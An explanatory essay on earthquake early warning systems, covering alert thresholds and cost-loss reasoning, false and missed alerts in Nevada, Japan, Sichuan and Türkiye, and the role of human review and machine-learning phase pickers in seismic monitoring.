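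Suppose a user 100 kilometres from an earthquake wants an alert whenever the system expects shaking of at least 2%*g*. It takes an earthquake of about magnitude 6.7 to shake the ground that much there, which the ideal system can recognise in about 4 seconds. The S waves take about 29 seconds to arrive, so the user gets about 25 seconds of warning. Another user, 65 kilometres away, wants an alert only for 10%*g* or more. That takes an earthquake of about magnitude 8, which the system needs about 18 seconds to recognise. The S waves arrive after 18.6 seconds, so this user gets less than a second of warning. Real systems are slower because they need time to transmit and process data.

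In the 2019 study, researchers examined how accurate alerts would be if the system immediately knew an earthquake's final magnitude and location. Even this system would make mistakes, because shaking at the same distance from the same earthquake typically varies by a factor of two. The researchers simulated 10 million earthquakes for a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20%*g*, and tried different alert thresholds.

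| Chance of damaging shaking needed for an alert | Damaging earthquakes caught | Damaging earthquakes missed | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 98% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 72% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 27% | 70% |

A warning system that sends an alert only when damage is more likely than not will miss most damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, and although each has only a slight chance of shaking a place unexpectedly hard, together they cause most of the damaging shaking at any one place.

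The cost-loss rule applies here too, though Minson and colleagues use the inverse ratio, *r*, which is the preventable damage divided by the cost of acting. A person who gets under a table loses a few seconds and may avoid a serious injury, so *r* is large. In their example, a printer loses $200 by stopping the presses and $1,000 if they jam, so *r* is 5.

By their figures, a user who acts at the 10% threshold does so correctly in 73 of 100 damaging earthquakes and unnecessarily about 170 times. If each action costs 1, the total is about 243. For the printer, each jam costs 5, so preventing 73 jams saves 365. The net saving is about 122, or about 24% of the 500 that all 100 jams would have cost. At the 50% threshold, the saving is 20%. For a user whose damage is only twice as bad as the precaution (*r* = 2), acting at the 10% threshold costs more than it saves, while acting at the 50% threshold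 still saves about 8%. For a person with *r* = 100, the saving is 71% at the 10% threshold and 28% at the 50% threshold.

These calculations support early, frequent alerts for people who only have to take cover. They leave out any effect of false alarms on whether people respond next time, and in 2019 there was no robust research on what the public wanted from early warning. They also don't distinguish between the minimum magnitude and the minimum shaking that trigger an alert. McGuire and colleagues found that ShakeAlert could raise its minimum magnitude to about 5.5, which would cut alerts for small earthquakes, without giving people less warning in large ones. Raising the minimum predicted shaking from MMI 4 to MMI 5, however, would shorten warning times considerably. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the magnitude 7.8 earthquake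 in Türkiye in February 2023 and found almost identical alert times for MMI 3 and MMI 4.

### Decisions made before the earthquake

The USGS and the three states' emergency agencies set minimum thresholds for each delivery method, and licensed operators can choose stricter ones. Wireless Emergency Alerts go to places where ShakeAlert expects shaking of at least MMI 4 from an earthquake with an estimated magnitude of at least 5.0. MyShake uses lower thresholds of magnitude 4.5 and MMI 3, so it sends more alerts, and to larger areas.

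The designers also decide in advance how much evidence the software needs, and the same compromise between speed and accuracy then applies to every earthquake. ShakeAlert requires detections at four or more stations, which makes a false alert from a faulty sensor or passing lorry less likely but adds a delay where stations are far apart. For the first five seconds after a detection, Version 3's "Alert Pause" limits alerts to places within 100 kilometres of the epicentre, according to *Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities*. This alerts the people who need it soonest and gives the software time to improve its estimate before alerting those further away.

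Mistakes in these decisions can affect alerts issued long afterwards. When a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, ShakeAlert gave EPIC's magnitude estimate much more weight than FinDer's, even once FinDer had data from more of the earthquake. EPIC uses only the first few seconds of data from each station, so the combined estimate could not have reached 7.1 even if every data link had worked. At most 30% of the recorded sites with MMI 6 shaking could have received a usable warning, and none of those with MMI 7 or more could have.

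The people who choose the tests for warning software in effect decide which kinds of failure its developers will try to fix. USGS staff test new software by replaying old earthquakes. Before Ridgecrest, most of their measures rewarded correct magnitudes for small and moderate earthquakes and penalised false alerts, which helped make false alerts rare enough for a public launch. But the large earthquakes in the test set came from a time when there were fewer stations, and the tests did not reveal how badly the software tracked a growing rupture. After Ridgecrest, the staff added many more earthquakes to the test set. They also began to reward long warnings at strongly shaken sites and to penalise alerting too widely.

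*Earthquake Early Warning Riskwork* (2023), based on 36 interviews with people who worked on ShakeAlert between 2019 and 2021, found that even they were unsure about parts of the system's purpose and how people would use it. The researchers were concerned that this uncertainty had left social scientists and user communities with fewer chances to take part in decisions. Those chances matter more in earthquake warning than in tsunami warning, because nobody can correct a badly chosen threshold once an earthquake has started.

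### During the alert and after it

Someone can still cancel an alert after it goes out. In the 80-kilometre example, if a person decided to cancel 10 seconds after the first message and delivery again took 5 seconds, the cancellation would reach phones at 20.5 seconds. Most people would already be under a table by then. If the cancellation was a mistake, they might come out of cover about two seconds before the S waves arrived. It is therefore safer to wait until the expected shaking should have come, when cancelling can only shorten the disruption.

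Machines can act in the seconds after a warning because their owners have already decided what they should do. An operator can set ShakeAlert messages to slow trains or close pipelines. Railways may also choose their own detection method. Japan's high-speed rail network, the Shinkansen, has a separate early warning algorithm that uses a formula to estimate magnitude. The railway's managers are over the loop because they choose the method before an earthquake. *Improving the Rapidity of Magnitude Estimation for Earthquake Early Warning Systems* proposes a version of the formula that accounts for how much of the P wave has arrived, and reports about 21% fewer missed warnings on past records.

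Some actions cost too much to trigger automatically at a low alert threshold. Minson and colleagues cite a cost of more than $250 million for the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, and doubt that early warning suits nuclear plants. For trains, a sensible preset response may be to slow down first and stop only if the estimated shaking rises, because slowing for a false alert causes little disruption.

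After the earthquake, people have time to examine what the software did. USGS software produces a summary of each detection with an estimated peak magnitude of at least 3.5, and staff review those of 4.0 or more. The Willits summary appeared about five minutes after the earthquake. Its warning times don't include the time alerts take to reach phones, so a reviewer checking whether people in Ukiah had been warned would also need data from the phone networks. Such reviews can improve later alerts, but slowly. Version 3, which includes the main changes prompted by Ridgecrest, went live in March 2024, nearly five years after that earthquake.

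### What does "30% accuracy" mean?

*The Government's Earthquake Warning System Has a 30% Accuracy Rate* (Phelan, 2026), published by Gizmodo in July 2026, described a learned model that had apparently done much better than ShakeAlert. The 30% figure comes from *Rapid earthquake magnitude classification via P-wave strains from borehole strainmeters* (Sawi, McGuire and colleagues, 2026), which examined ShakeAlert's estimates for 55 earthquakes in California. Three were of magnitude 5.4 or more. ShakeAlert's highest estimate reached 5.4 for those three and for seven smaller ones, so it was right about three of the ten earthquakes it placed at or above that magnitude.

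That 30% is ShakeAlert's precision, the share of its positive results that were right. With only ten positive results, the long-run precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. ShakeAlert missed none of the three larger earthquakes, and it put 48 of the 55, or 87%, in the correct class. That accuracy figure isn't very informative either, because classifying every earthquake as small would have scored 95% while missing all three larger ones.

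The seven errors were real earthquakes that ShakeAlert had overestimated, so alerts for them would have gone to too many people. The comparison covers January 2021 to February 2024, just before Version 3 went live, but the overestimates may have persisted. Sawi and colleagues note that the current version's peak estimates are too high for earthquakes between magnitude 4 and 5.5, and the peak estimate for Willits was half a unit too high.

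The learned model uses many small decision trees to classify an earthquake as above or below magnitude 5.4 from four seconds of data at one station. Its precision was 79%, but it missed about a fifth of the recordings from larger earthquakes. The 79% comes from borehole strainmeters, instruments that measure how rock stretches, and not from fibre-optic cables, as Phelan says. The researchers trained the model on strainmeter data because their cable had recorded very few large earthquakes. When they applied it to cable recordings of the December 2024 Cape Mendocino earthquake, it classified 96% of them correctly. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one earthquake and a cable on land, where ocean waves and currents don't disturb the signal.

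They ran all these tests afterwards, with P-wave arrivals that people had picked or checked, whereas ShakeAlert had to find the arrivals in real time. They propose the model as a "tripwire" that would alert a fixed stretch of coast when an offshore cable detected a large earthquake. This could save seconds where the seafloor has few seismometers. People would still have to choose the stretch beforehand and decide how many missed earthquakes to accept in return for fewer false alarms.

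### Phones as seismometers

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses the motion sensors in ordinary phones instead of a network of seismometers. When a phone detects a sudden change in acceleration, it sends the recording and its approximate location to a server, which combines reports from many phones to determine whether an earthquake has occurred. The system sends alerts only for estimated magnitudes of at least 4.5. People get a "Be Aware" notification if the expected shaking is MMI 3 or more, and a loud "Take Action" alert that takes over the phone if it is MMI 5 or more. The system can work in countries that have no earthquake warning system of their own. In June 2026 it warned people in Venezuela before shaking from earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 reached them, according to an Associated Press report published by WTOP.

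On 23 April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck the Sea of Marmara, south-west of Istanbul. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google staff, reports that Android's system detected it after 5.31 seconds. Türkiye had only two seismic stations within 30 kilometres of the epicentre, while 560 phones triggered in the same area. The system's first magnitude estimate was 4.83. The estimate passed 5.0 less than four seconds later, reached 5.82 after 12.7 seconds and levelled off at about 6.0 after 17 seconds. The system sent alerts to more than 16 million phones.

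Mousavi and colleagues calculate that 90% of the people in the area with at least weak shaking could have received the quieter "Be Aware" alert in time, with a median warning of 56 seconds. About 8 million people experienced MMI 5 or more, but the loud "Take Action" alerts covered only about 117,000 of them and came 7 to 18 seconds too late. The system had underestimated the final magnitude, which made the "Take Action" area too small. Most of the people left out had already received a "Be Aware" alert.

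This is the trade-off that Minson and colleagues described. An alert for weak shaking could go out while the estimate was still low, but an alert for strong shaking had to wait until it was too late. The 90% therefore also doesn't measure how well the system warns people in danger. It assumes everyone has a working Android phone online, and the researchers partly relied on Google users' own reports to decide where people had felt weak shaking. Among 67,056 users who answered a survey attached to the alert, 50.5% said it came before the shaking, 26.9% during it and 22.6% afterwards. Most of those within 50 kilometres of the epicentre received it during or after the shaking. In the survey, 92% called the alert useful, though people who found it useful may have been more willing to answer.

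The system then failed to alert anyone to the aftershocks. It estimated one at magnitude 4.13, too low for an alert, while other agencies' estimates ranged from 4.7 to 5.9. Waves from the main earthquake were still arriving, and Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people handling their phones after the first alert may also have disturbed the measurements. A later aftershock of magnitude 5.0 came 22 seconds after a smaller one, and the system did not detect it as a separate earthquake.

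## What happened when earthquake warnings were wrong?

Between February 2023 and October 2026, earthquake warning systems in four countries made large public errors. ShakeAlert issued a warning for an earthquake that never happened, systems in Japan and China greatly overestimated real earthquakes, and Google's phone network greatly underestimated a disastrous one. All four systems are automatic, and as far as anyone has reported, none of the errors depended on a learned model.

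### Five faulty stations in Nevada

At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert published a message about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no shaking occurred. USGS's automatic summary listed about 7 seconds of warning before moderate shaking in Carson City and about 12 seconds before light shaking in Reno. Fang (2025) reports in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* that the alert reached people in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away, and that USGS cancelled it several minutes later.

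USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five seismometers near the California-Nevada border. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned. A fourth was faulty. The fifth was in a built-up area and picked up local noise, which is common there but rarely strong enough to matter.

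ShakeAlert's four-station minimum is a strong protection only if stations fail independently. Suppose each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at a particular moment. The chance that four given stations are all wrong at that moment is then one in a trillion (0.001⁴). If three of them depend on one communications link that fails as often as a station does, two failures are enough, and the chance rises to one in a million (0.001²). Nobody has published the real probabilities, but the stations near Reno had this weakness, and three separate faults there produced five false readings.

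The software also has filters for bad data. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab told the *New York Times* that it should have discarded these readings but did not (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said early findings pointed to a faulty power system at one station. Operators disconnected some of the Nevada stations while they investigated. Lux said the false alert was the first warning ShakeAlert had sent by mistake since it began issuing them in October 2019.

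Within a week, five members of Congress wrote to the director of USGS (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They asked why several stations would report shaking that had not occurred, how ShakeAlert checks odd readings before it alerts the public, how USGS was assessing the effects with local emergency managers, and what criteria trigger an alert. In an account published in January, USGS answered the first question in detail but the second only in outline. It said that the safeguards "proved insufficient" and that it was working on how the software recognises false triggers. USGS called the analysis preliminary and gave no date for the changes.

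California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the false alert drew attention to federal cuts and layoffs, while the Department of the Interior called the cause purely technical. Poor maintenance can cause technical faults, but nothing in USGS's account connects these faults with the cuts.

In March 2026, USGS's automatic detection system listed several more earthquakes that had not happened, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). No phones sounded an alarm, and none would have even if the same readings had reached ShakeAlert, because the magnitudes were well below the public alert thresholds. A minimum magnitude therefore prevents public alerts for false detections of small earthquakes, whatever their cause, but it did not help in December, when the false estimate was 5.9.

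### Magnitude 9.9 in Japan

At about 12:38 p.m. on 16 October 2026, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. It was so far from Japan that the strongest shaking there was level 1 on the Japanese intensity scale, which is barely perceptible. At 12:40 the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) warned the public of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. The warning predicted shaking of up to level 7, the top of the scale, and covered an area from Hokkaido in the north to the Tokai region in central Japan, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues*.

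The agency cancelled the warning eight minutes later. It had never cancelled a public earthquake warning before, according to NOWnews' *日史上首度！氣象廳地震警報烏龍 新幹線停駛、官房長官急趕官邸*. Trains on part of the Tokaido Shinkansen remained stopped until about 1 p.m., and the cancellation tone startled some people a second time.

The software's first estimates were reasonable, at about magnitude 6 to 7, as 聯合新聞網's *日本地震速報誤判9.9強震 手機警報大響、新幹線急停* reports. According to Jiji Press' *震度７の緊急地震速報取り消し*, it first placed the source well east of Kamchatka, too far from Japan. Because waves weaken as they travel, the same signal implies a larger earthquake if the source is farther away, and magnitude formulas correct for this. The software used a formula meant for earthquakes near Japan, which gave a magnitude of 9.9. To forecast the shaking, it then moved the source to the northern Kuril Islands, which are much closer, but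 kept the magnitude. It therefore forecast much stronger shaking than the signal warranted.

JMA had already introduced safeguards against both parts of the error. After a false warning about an earthquake near the island of Torishima in 2020, the agency stopped calculating magnitude with readings from stations more than 700 kilometres from the estimated source. That setting was lost in a 2022 system update, according to Jiji Press' *Programming Errors behind False Oct. Quake Warning in Japan*. In October 2026, the software used readings from about 1,800 kilometres away, according to 联合早报's *日本气象厅称地震乌龙警报源于防误报功能失灵*.

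The second safeguard, from 2023, required the software to use the same location for magnitude and shaking, but Jiji Press' *緊急地震速報「震度７」誤発表、計算プログラムにミス* explains that programmers had not fully implemented it. Either safeguard would probably have prevented the warning if it had worked. The missing 700-kilometre rule went unnoticed for four years because ordinary earthquakes close to Japan do not depend on it. If staff had replayed the Torishima earthquake after the 2022 update, they would probably have found the problem that day.

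A third safeguard dated from 2016. In August of that year, a power fault at one station in Chiba led JMA to forecast a magnitude 9.1 earthquake that did not happen. JMA announced in *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016) that it would reject impossibly large readings and put an upper limit on magnitude. The largest earthquake on record, in Chile in 1960, was magnitude 9.5. Either the limit was above 9.9 or it did not apply to the calculation that failed in 2026.

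JMA's software also mistook a distant earthquake for a local one on 8 June 2026, when waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines led JMA to announce a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in northern Miyagi, according to 気象庁's *配信資料に関するお知らせ* (2026). The announcement was a forecast, which JMA issues at a lower threshold than public warnings. The agency said it would look for a better way to recognise distant earthquakes, but evidently had not found one by October.

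Hours after the October warning, officials could not rule out another false one, according to 聯合新聞網's *日地震速報誤判9.9強震 氣象廳：兩度標錯震央、不排除再發生*. JMA made an emergency fix by the next day and had corrected both programming errors by 17 November, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*.

Jiji Press reports that the mobile network NTT Docomo failed to pass the false warning on to its customers because of a problem in its own system. The same problem might have kept a real warning from them.

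### A private alert in Sichuan

At 8:26 a.m. on 24 August 2026, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck Yibin, in China's Sichuan province. Five seconds later the Institute of Care-life, a disaster-reduction laboratory in Chengdu, issued an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. An earthquake of that size releases about 32,000 times as much energy as the real one.

According to the institute's account in Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), its software cut the magnitude estimate from 7.7 to 6.4 within a second, and to 3.7 a second after that. The estimate was 4.1 at the eighth second and had settled at 3.9 by the seventeenth. The institute apologised and said it would investigate, but it has not explained which readings produced the 7.7 estimate.

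It also argued that some deviation is inevitable, because the software has to estimate an earthquake's size before it has finished. That is a reasonable defence of ShakeAlert's half-unit error at Willits. The defence is weak here, because an unfinished earthquake explains why an estimate might start too low and climb, but not why it would start three units too high.

The software could have stopped the alert by waiting for two consecutive estimates to agree within half a magnitude unit. This rule would have held the alert for three seconds, until the eighth second, when an estimate of 4.1 followed one of 3.7. No person could have compared the estimates in that time. In a real large earthquake, however, S waves would travel about 10 kilometres during the same delay, so some people close to it would lose their warning.

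The China Earthquake Administration (CEA), which runs the official warning network, treated the alert mainly as a breach of the rules on who may issue warnings. Its claims, as Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reports them, are that:

- the institute had agreements to distribute official alerts in Sichuan and Xinjiang, but none that let it issue its own;
- it nevertheless issued its own in five other regions in 2026, and ignored orders to stop;
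- Sichuan's earthquake authority ended its agreement on 22 July;
- the institute sent the August alert nationwide under the official network's name, through Honor, vivo and Meizu phones and Xiaotiancai smartwatches.

The CEA is not neutral, because its network competes with the institute's. In its reported replies, the institute defended its accuracy but did not answer the accusations about authorisation. If the CEA's dates are right, the institute's alerts were still reaching phones a month after its agreement ended and it lost permission to distribute any.

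Under Chinese law, only the earthquake authorities may release earthquake information. The China Earthquake Administration says 27 provincial-level regions also require early warnings to go out through a single system run by the provincial authority, and forbid anyone else to issue them. Companies may distribute the official alerts after technical tests and a trial period, and 30 organisations, including Huawei, Xiaomi and Tencent, have agreements to do so.

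With a single issuer, people don't receive contradictory alerts. The official network says that on 24 August it alerted more than 10 million users six seconds after the earthquake, one second after the institute's alert, so some people may have received both. But when a single issuer misses an earthquake, no other network warns people, so China's rule trades more misses for fewer false alarms. Whether that is the right choice depends on how accurate each network is over many earthquakes, which can't be determined from one bad alert.

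### A missed disaster in Türkiye

In the most serious of the four errors, Google's Android system detected a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in southern Türkiye but estimated its magnitude at only 4.5 to 4.9. The earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, when most people were asleep. A second large earthquake followed about nine hours later, and more than 50,000 people died.

Google's Android earthquake alert system underestimated the first of the two large earthquakes that struck Turkey in February 2023, and sent just 469 of its loud "Take Action" alerts. BBC News reported the figure in July 2025, drawing on a paper in *Science* by Richard Allen and colleagues. Around 10 million people were close enough to the epicentre to qualify for the loud alert, and some could have had as much as 35 seconds of warning. About half a million people received the quieter "Be Aware" notification, which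 is much less likely to wake someone. The system also underestimated the second earthquake, but sent 8,158 loud alerts and nearly 4 million quiet ones.

Google's researchers later revised the algorithms and replayed the first earthquake. In the replay, the new version sent 10 million "Take Action" alerts and 67 million "Be Aware" alerts. This is good evidence that they found and fixed a fault, but they knew the right answer when they made the changes. The Marmara earthquake of April 2025 was a harder test because nobody knew about it beforehand, and the loud alerts still came too late.

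A miss is also harder to notice than a false alarm. Millions of people in Japan knew within minutes that the 9.9 was wrong, but someone who receives no alert may not know there should have been one. Google had said in 2023 that its system performed well in Türkiye, and almost two and a half years passed before the alert counts became public.

### Could a person have stopped them?

| Case | Alert withdrawn after | Public explanation after | Time for a person to check first? |
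|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2025 | Several minutes | 40 days (preliminary) | Not for the places nearest |
| Japan, 2026 | 8 minutes | 32 days | Probably |
| Sichuan, 2026 | Estimate corrected itself in 2 seconds | Cause not yet explained | No |
| Türkiye, 2023 | Does not apply | Almost 2½ years | No |

A person might have recognised the Nevada error, because only five stations contributed to the message, whereas ShakeAlert's final estimate at Willits drew on 200. But data from more stations takes time to arrive, and Reno had only about 12 seconds before shaking would have reached it. There was more time to review the Bay Area alert, since S waves from Carson City would have taken well over a minute to get there. But a real magnitude 5.9 earthquake would have caused hardly any shaking that far away, so a stricter threshold for distant places would have spared people there the alarm without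 human review.

In Türkiye, a seismologist could have corrected Google's warning only with readings that Google's server did not have. A reviewer looking at the same phone data would have seen an earthquake of magnitude 4.9 at most and no obvious reason to wake 10 million people.

Japan had time to check the warning. The northern Kuril Islands are roughly 1,000 kilometres from eastern Hokkaido, so S waves take about four minutes to get there and longer to reach central Japan. The warning went out about two minutes after the earthquake. A duty scientist could have taken 20 seconds to check it and still left people in Hokkaido more than a minute to take cover. The magnitude of 9.9 was alone a reason for doubt, since nobody has ever recorded an earthquake that large.

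But rejecting an estimate because it is unprecedented is risky. Japan had no instrumental record of a magnitude 9 earthquake before March 2011 either, so a reviewer who did this would have rejected a correct estimate of the one that struck that month. The distance was a better reason to pause, because it made the magnitude uncertain and meant that a delay would do little harm. Japan could assign a person to check warnings only when the estimated source is hundreds of kilometres away, and leave the rest automatic.

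Even then, a working program would have done the same job sooner. JMA's staff had identified the dangers of impossible magnitudes in 2016, distant stations in 2020 and mismatched locations in 2023. The failure was in human work over the loop, because nobody confirmed that the old safeguards had survived an update or that the new one was complete. The Nevada case is similar in that ShakeAlert's designers had anticipated bad data, but evidently not this combination of faults.

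People cancelled the alerts in Nevada and Japan, but it took them minutes, too long to spare anyone the fright. The cancellations still helped railways and officials decide whether to keep everything stopped. In Japan, the affected Shinkansen trains were moving again about 12 minutes after the cancellation.

### Do false alerts cost trust?

False earthquake alerts could damage public confidence in USGS, which Mullin and colleagues called essential, but there is little direct evidence on whether they do. After the overestimate at Willits sent alerts as far as Reno, Rowe, the Nevada seismologist, said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*). But a seismologist understands why the alert was wrong and may be more forgiving than someone who was woken by it.

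Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, studied 511 posts on the social network X about Google's alerts in the Marmara earthquake. They used Gemini, Google's language model, to label each post on matters such as timing, usefulness and trust. People who received the alert before the shaking were much more likely to call it useful and say they would trust the system in future. About 7% of posts were negative about the system, mostly because the writer had expected an alert and got none.

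This suggests that late and missing alerts reduce trust. It cannot show how a false alarm affects trust, because there was a real earthquake. The sample is also weak on trust, since one of the comparisons involving future trust uses only 30 posts. All but one of the researchers work at Google, and people who post about an alert are unlikely to be typical of those who receive it. The strongest result is that people who found an alert inaccurate also found it useless. This may partly reflect how the model labels complaints, because it could easily give both labels to a short, annoyed post.

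Tornado warnings offer more data, but the findings conflict. Simmons and Sutter found more casualties where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents said they took shelter. Residents also had little idea what that share was. Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, while the survey measured what people said they did, which may differ from what they do when a tornado is coming.

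A false earthquake alert wastes less of a person's time than a false tornado warning, because getting under a table takes only a few seconds. But false earthquake alerts could also do more harm if they make people hesitate, because someone who waits to see whether an alert is real may lose all of the warning time. Even a harmless message can annoy people, as when the MyShake app sounded a 2023 drill alert at 3:19 a.m., seven hours early, because of a mix-up over time zones.

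The damage that a false alarm does to later compliance, called D in the cost-loss rule, therefore remains mostly a guess for earthquakes. Operators could measure part of it from records they may already have. People who delete MyShake or switch off their phone's earthquake alerts have lost some confidence in the warnings. Operators could get a first estimate of the damage by comparing how many people did so before and after 4 December 2025, in places that received the false alert and places that did not.

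## What do forecasters still decide when they have minutes, hours or days?

Most earthquakes are too small to need a public warning, so seismologists can take minutes or hours to review them. They correct the software's output, then judge new software against the corrected records. Learned models are already used in this routine work, although they have no known role in the public earthquake warnings described so far.

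### Marking the waves

To locate an earthquake, a seismic network has to mark when the P and S waves reached each station. Seismologists call each mark a pick. At the wave speeds given earlier, each second between the two arrivals corresponds to about 8.4 kilometres between the station and the earthquake. An S pick that is half a second late therefore puts the earthquake about 4 kilometres too far from the station.

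Automatic pickers have long used a hand-written rule that divides the average strength of the signal over the last second or so by the average over a much longer period. They mark a wave's arrival when the ratio passes a set value. This works well for a sharp P wave in quiet ground. S waves are harder to detect because they arrive while the ground is already moving, so the ratio rises less. PhaseNet, a neural network, was trained on a large archive of recordings that analysts had picked by hand. It estimates the probability that a P or S wave is arriving at each instant of a recording.

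The Southern California Seismic Network runs PhaseNet on earthquakes below about magnitude 3, after the real-time software detects them and before an analyst reviews them. Tepp, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Improvements from incorporating machine learning algorithms into near real-time operational post-processing* that PhaseNet makes two to three times as many picks of wave arrivals as the old rule, with especially large gains for S waves. Its picks are slightly closer to those of analysts, and it produces more accurate epicentres. More earthquakes can therefore go into the final catalogue "with minimal analyst review", according to a seminar abstract from Iceland's Institute of Earth Sciences (2024).

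The network's real-time software also leaves groups of nearby picks that it could not combine into an earthquake. *Improving Automatic Post-Processing at the Southern California Seismic Network* (Tepp, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that there can be a few hundred a week and that only about 10% are real events. Analysts who check them spend most of that time on noise. A newer program uses PhaseNet to pick the waves again and a second machine-learning tool, GaMMA, to work out which picks belong together. It detects events in 65–70% of the groups that contain them, with a false event rate of around 5%.

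If 300 groups arrive in a week and 30 contain real events, the program finds about 20 and misses about 10. Missing ten tiny earthquakes puts nobody in immediate danger, although seismologists use small earthquakes to map hidden faults. The network said in 2024 that it aimed to end analysts' review of these groups. This is a sensible place to save labour, but the network can measure the program's detection rate only because analysts have reviewed the same groups. If they stop completely, nobody will notice a fall in that rate to 50%.

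### Accepting picks instead of making them

In 2025, analysts at the Swiss Seismological Service still re-picked earthquakes from scratch. In *Advancing Operational Earthquake Monitoring at Local and Regional Scales*, Jozinović, Clinton and colleagues (2025) propose that analysts instead review the machine's picks and accept them in most cases. Their tool supplies everything an analyst would record: the seismic wave's arrival time, the uncertainty in that time, and whether the ground first moved up or down, which helps show how the fault slipped.

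The number of picks makes this attractive. *Test-Time Augmentations and Quality Controls for Improving Regional Seismic Phase Picking* describes a learned picker that found about 190,000 P and S arrivals for 300 earthquakes in Japan, compared with about 22,000 in the official catalogue. At five seconds a pick, a person would need about 53 minutes per earthquake to check the machine's picks and about 6 minutes to check the catalogue's.

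Analysts make a second measurement when they re-pick an earthquake, but they may not when they accept the software's pick. The mark on the screen may also influence where they think the wave begins, much as the AI's estimates influenced the pathologists in the tissue experiment. Analysts and software would then agree more often even if the picks were no better. A new picker trained on accepted picks may learn the previous one's mistakes.

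Picks that people made independently of a model can reveal serious faults in it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS*, tested PhaseNet on 1.6 million recordings of distant earthquakes in which analysts had already picked the P waves. The usual version, trained on earthquakes closer to the stations, did badly. When the researchers trained it from scratch on distant earthquakes, the share of the analysts' picks that it found rose by 741.5%, to more than eight times the original. Since that share can't exceed 100%, the usual version must have found less than 12% of the picks. If the analysts had only reviewed PhaseNet's own picks, they would have had no list of the arrivals it missed.

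A seismic network can limit this risk by restricting what the learned model does. *Leveraging deep learning in global 24/7 real-time earthquake monitoring* (Yeck, Patton and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at the US National Earthquake Information Center that kept the hand-written detector and passed its picks to three neural networks. These refined the arrival time, identified the type of wave and estimated the distance to the earthquake. The neural networks can improve or spoil a pick, but they can't create one where the old detector found nothing. The drawback is that they also can't recover waves it missed.

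Germany's earthquake survey has tested a system that gives each automatic location a quality score. *A quasi-real-time system for automatic local event monitoring in Germany* reports accuracy close to that of analysts in areas with many instruments. Analysts could use the scores to decide which locations to check first, if low scores do correspond to inaccurate locations.

### Japan's one-percent advisories

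After a large earthquake, officials have to decide within hours whether to tell the public that a larger one may follow. Off northern Japan, a fixed rule largely determines that decision.

The magnitude 7.7 Sanriku earthquake of 20 April 2026 struck at 4:52 p.m. Three minutes later, JMA issued a tsunami warning for parts of the coast, and at 5:08 it extended the warning to the Pacific coast of Aomori. The highest recorded wave was 0.8 metres. At 7:30 p.m., more than two and a half hours after the earthquake, JMA issued a separate advisory about a possible larger earthquake, because the Sanriku earthquake's location and magnitude met criteria in the national plan, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion.

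CP24's *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026) reports that officials put the chance of a megaquake, an earthquake of roughly magnitude 8 or more, at 1% in the following week or so, compared with 0.1% normally. The 1% comes from counting how often earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more around the world have led to a megaquake nearby within a week, and no learned model is involved. Because the figure is an average over many past earthquakes, it reflects little of what made this one more or less dangerous than others.

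JMA issues the advisory when an earthquake of at least magnitude 7.0 strikes in or near the zone where the government expects giant earthquakes along the Japan and Chishima trenches. Its staff use judgement to work out the location and magnitude, so the advisory takes hours. In April their exact figure hardly mattered, because even the US estimate of 7.4 was well above the threshold. A magnitude 6.9 earthquake in the same area on 9 November 2025 fell just below the threshold. A month later a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off northern Japan led to the first such advisory, but no giant earthquake followed.

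Experts have a larger role along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's southern coast, where JMA convenes a committee of seismologists. Magnitude thresholds also apply there, but the committee may have to assess slow slip on the plate boundary. Slow slip produces no sudden shock whose magnitude could be compared with a threshold, so the experts have to judge whether the movement is unusual.

In April, officials asked people in 182 towns to carry on with their daily lives but be better prepared. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told them to confirm their shelters and evacuation routes and to check their emergency food and grab bags, so that they could run at once. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution against a 1% risk is worth taking only if the harm it would prevent in a disaster is more than 100 times the harm it does. For someone who lives near the shore, checking a bag easily meets that standard,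 but leaving home for a week may not. A care home whose residents can't run from a tsunami might reasonably decide differently from the family next door. Under the stronger of its Nankai alerts, the government asks people in certain areas to leave beforehand if they couldn't escape in time.

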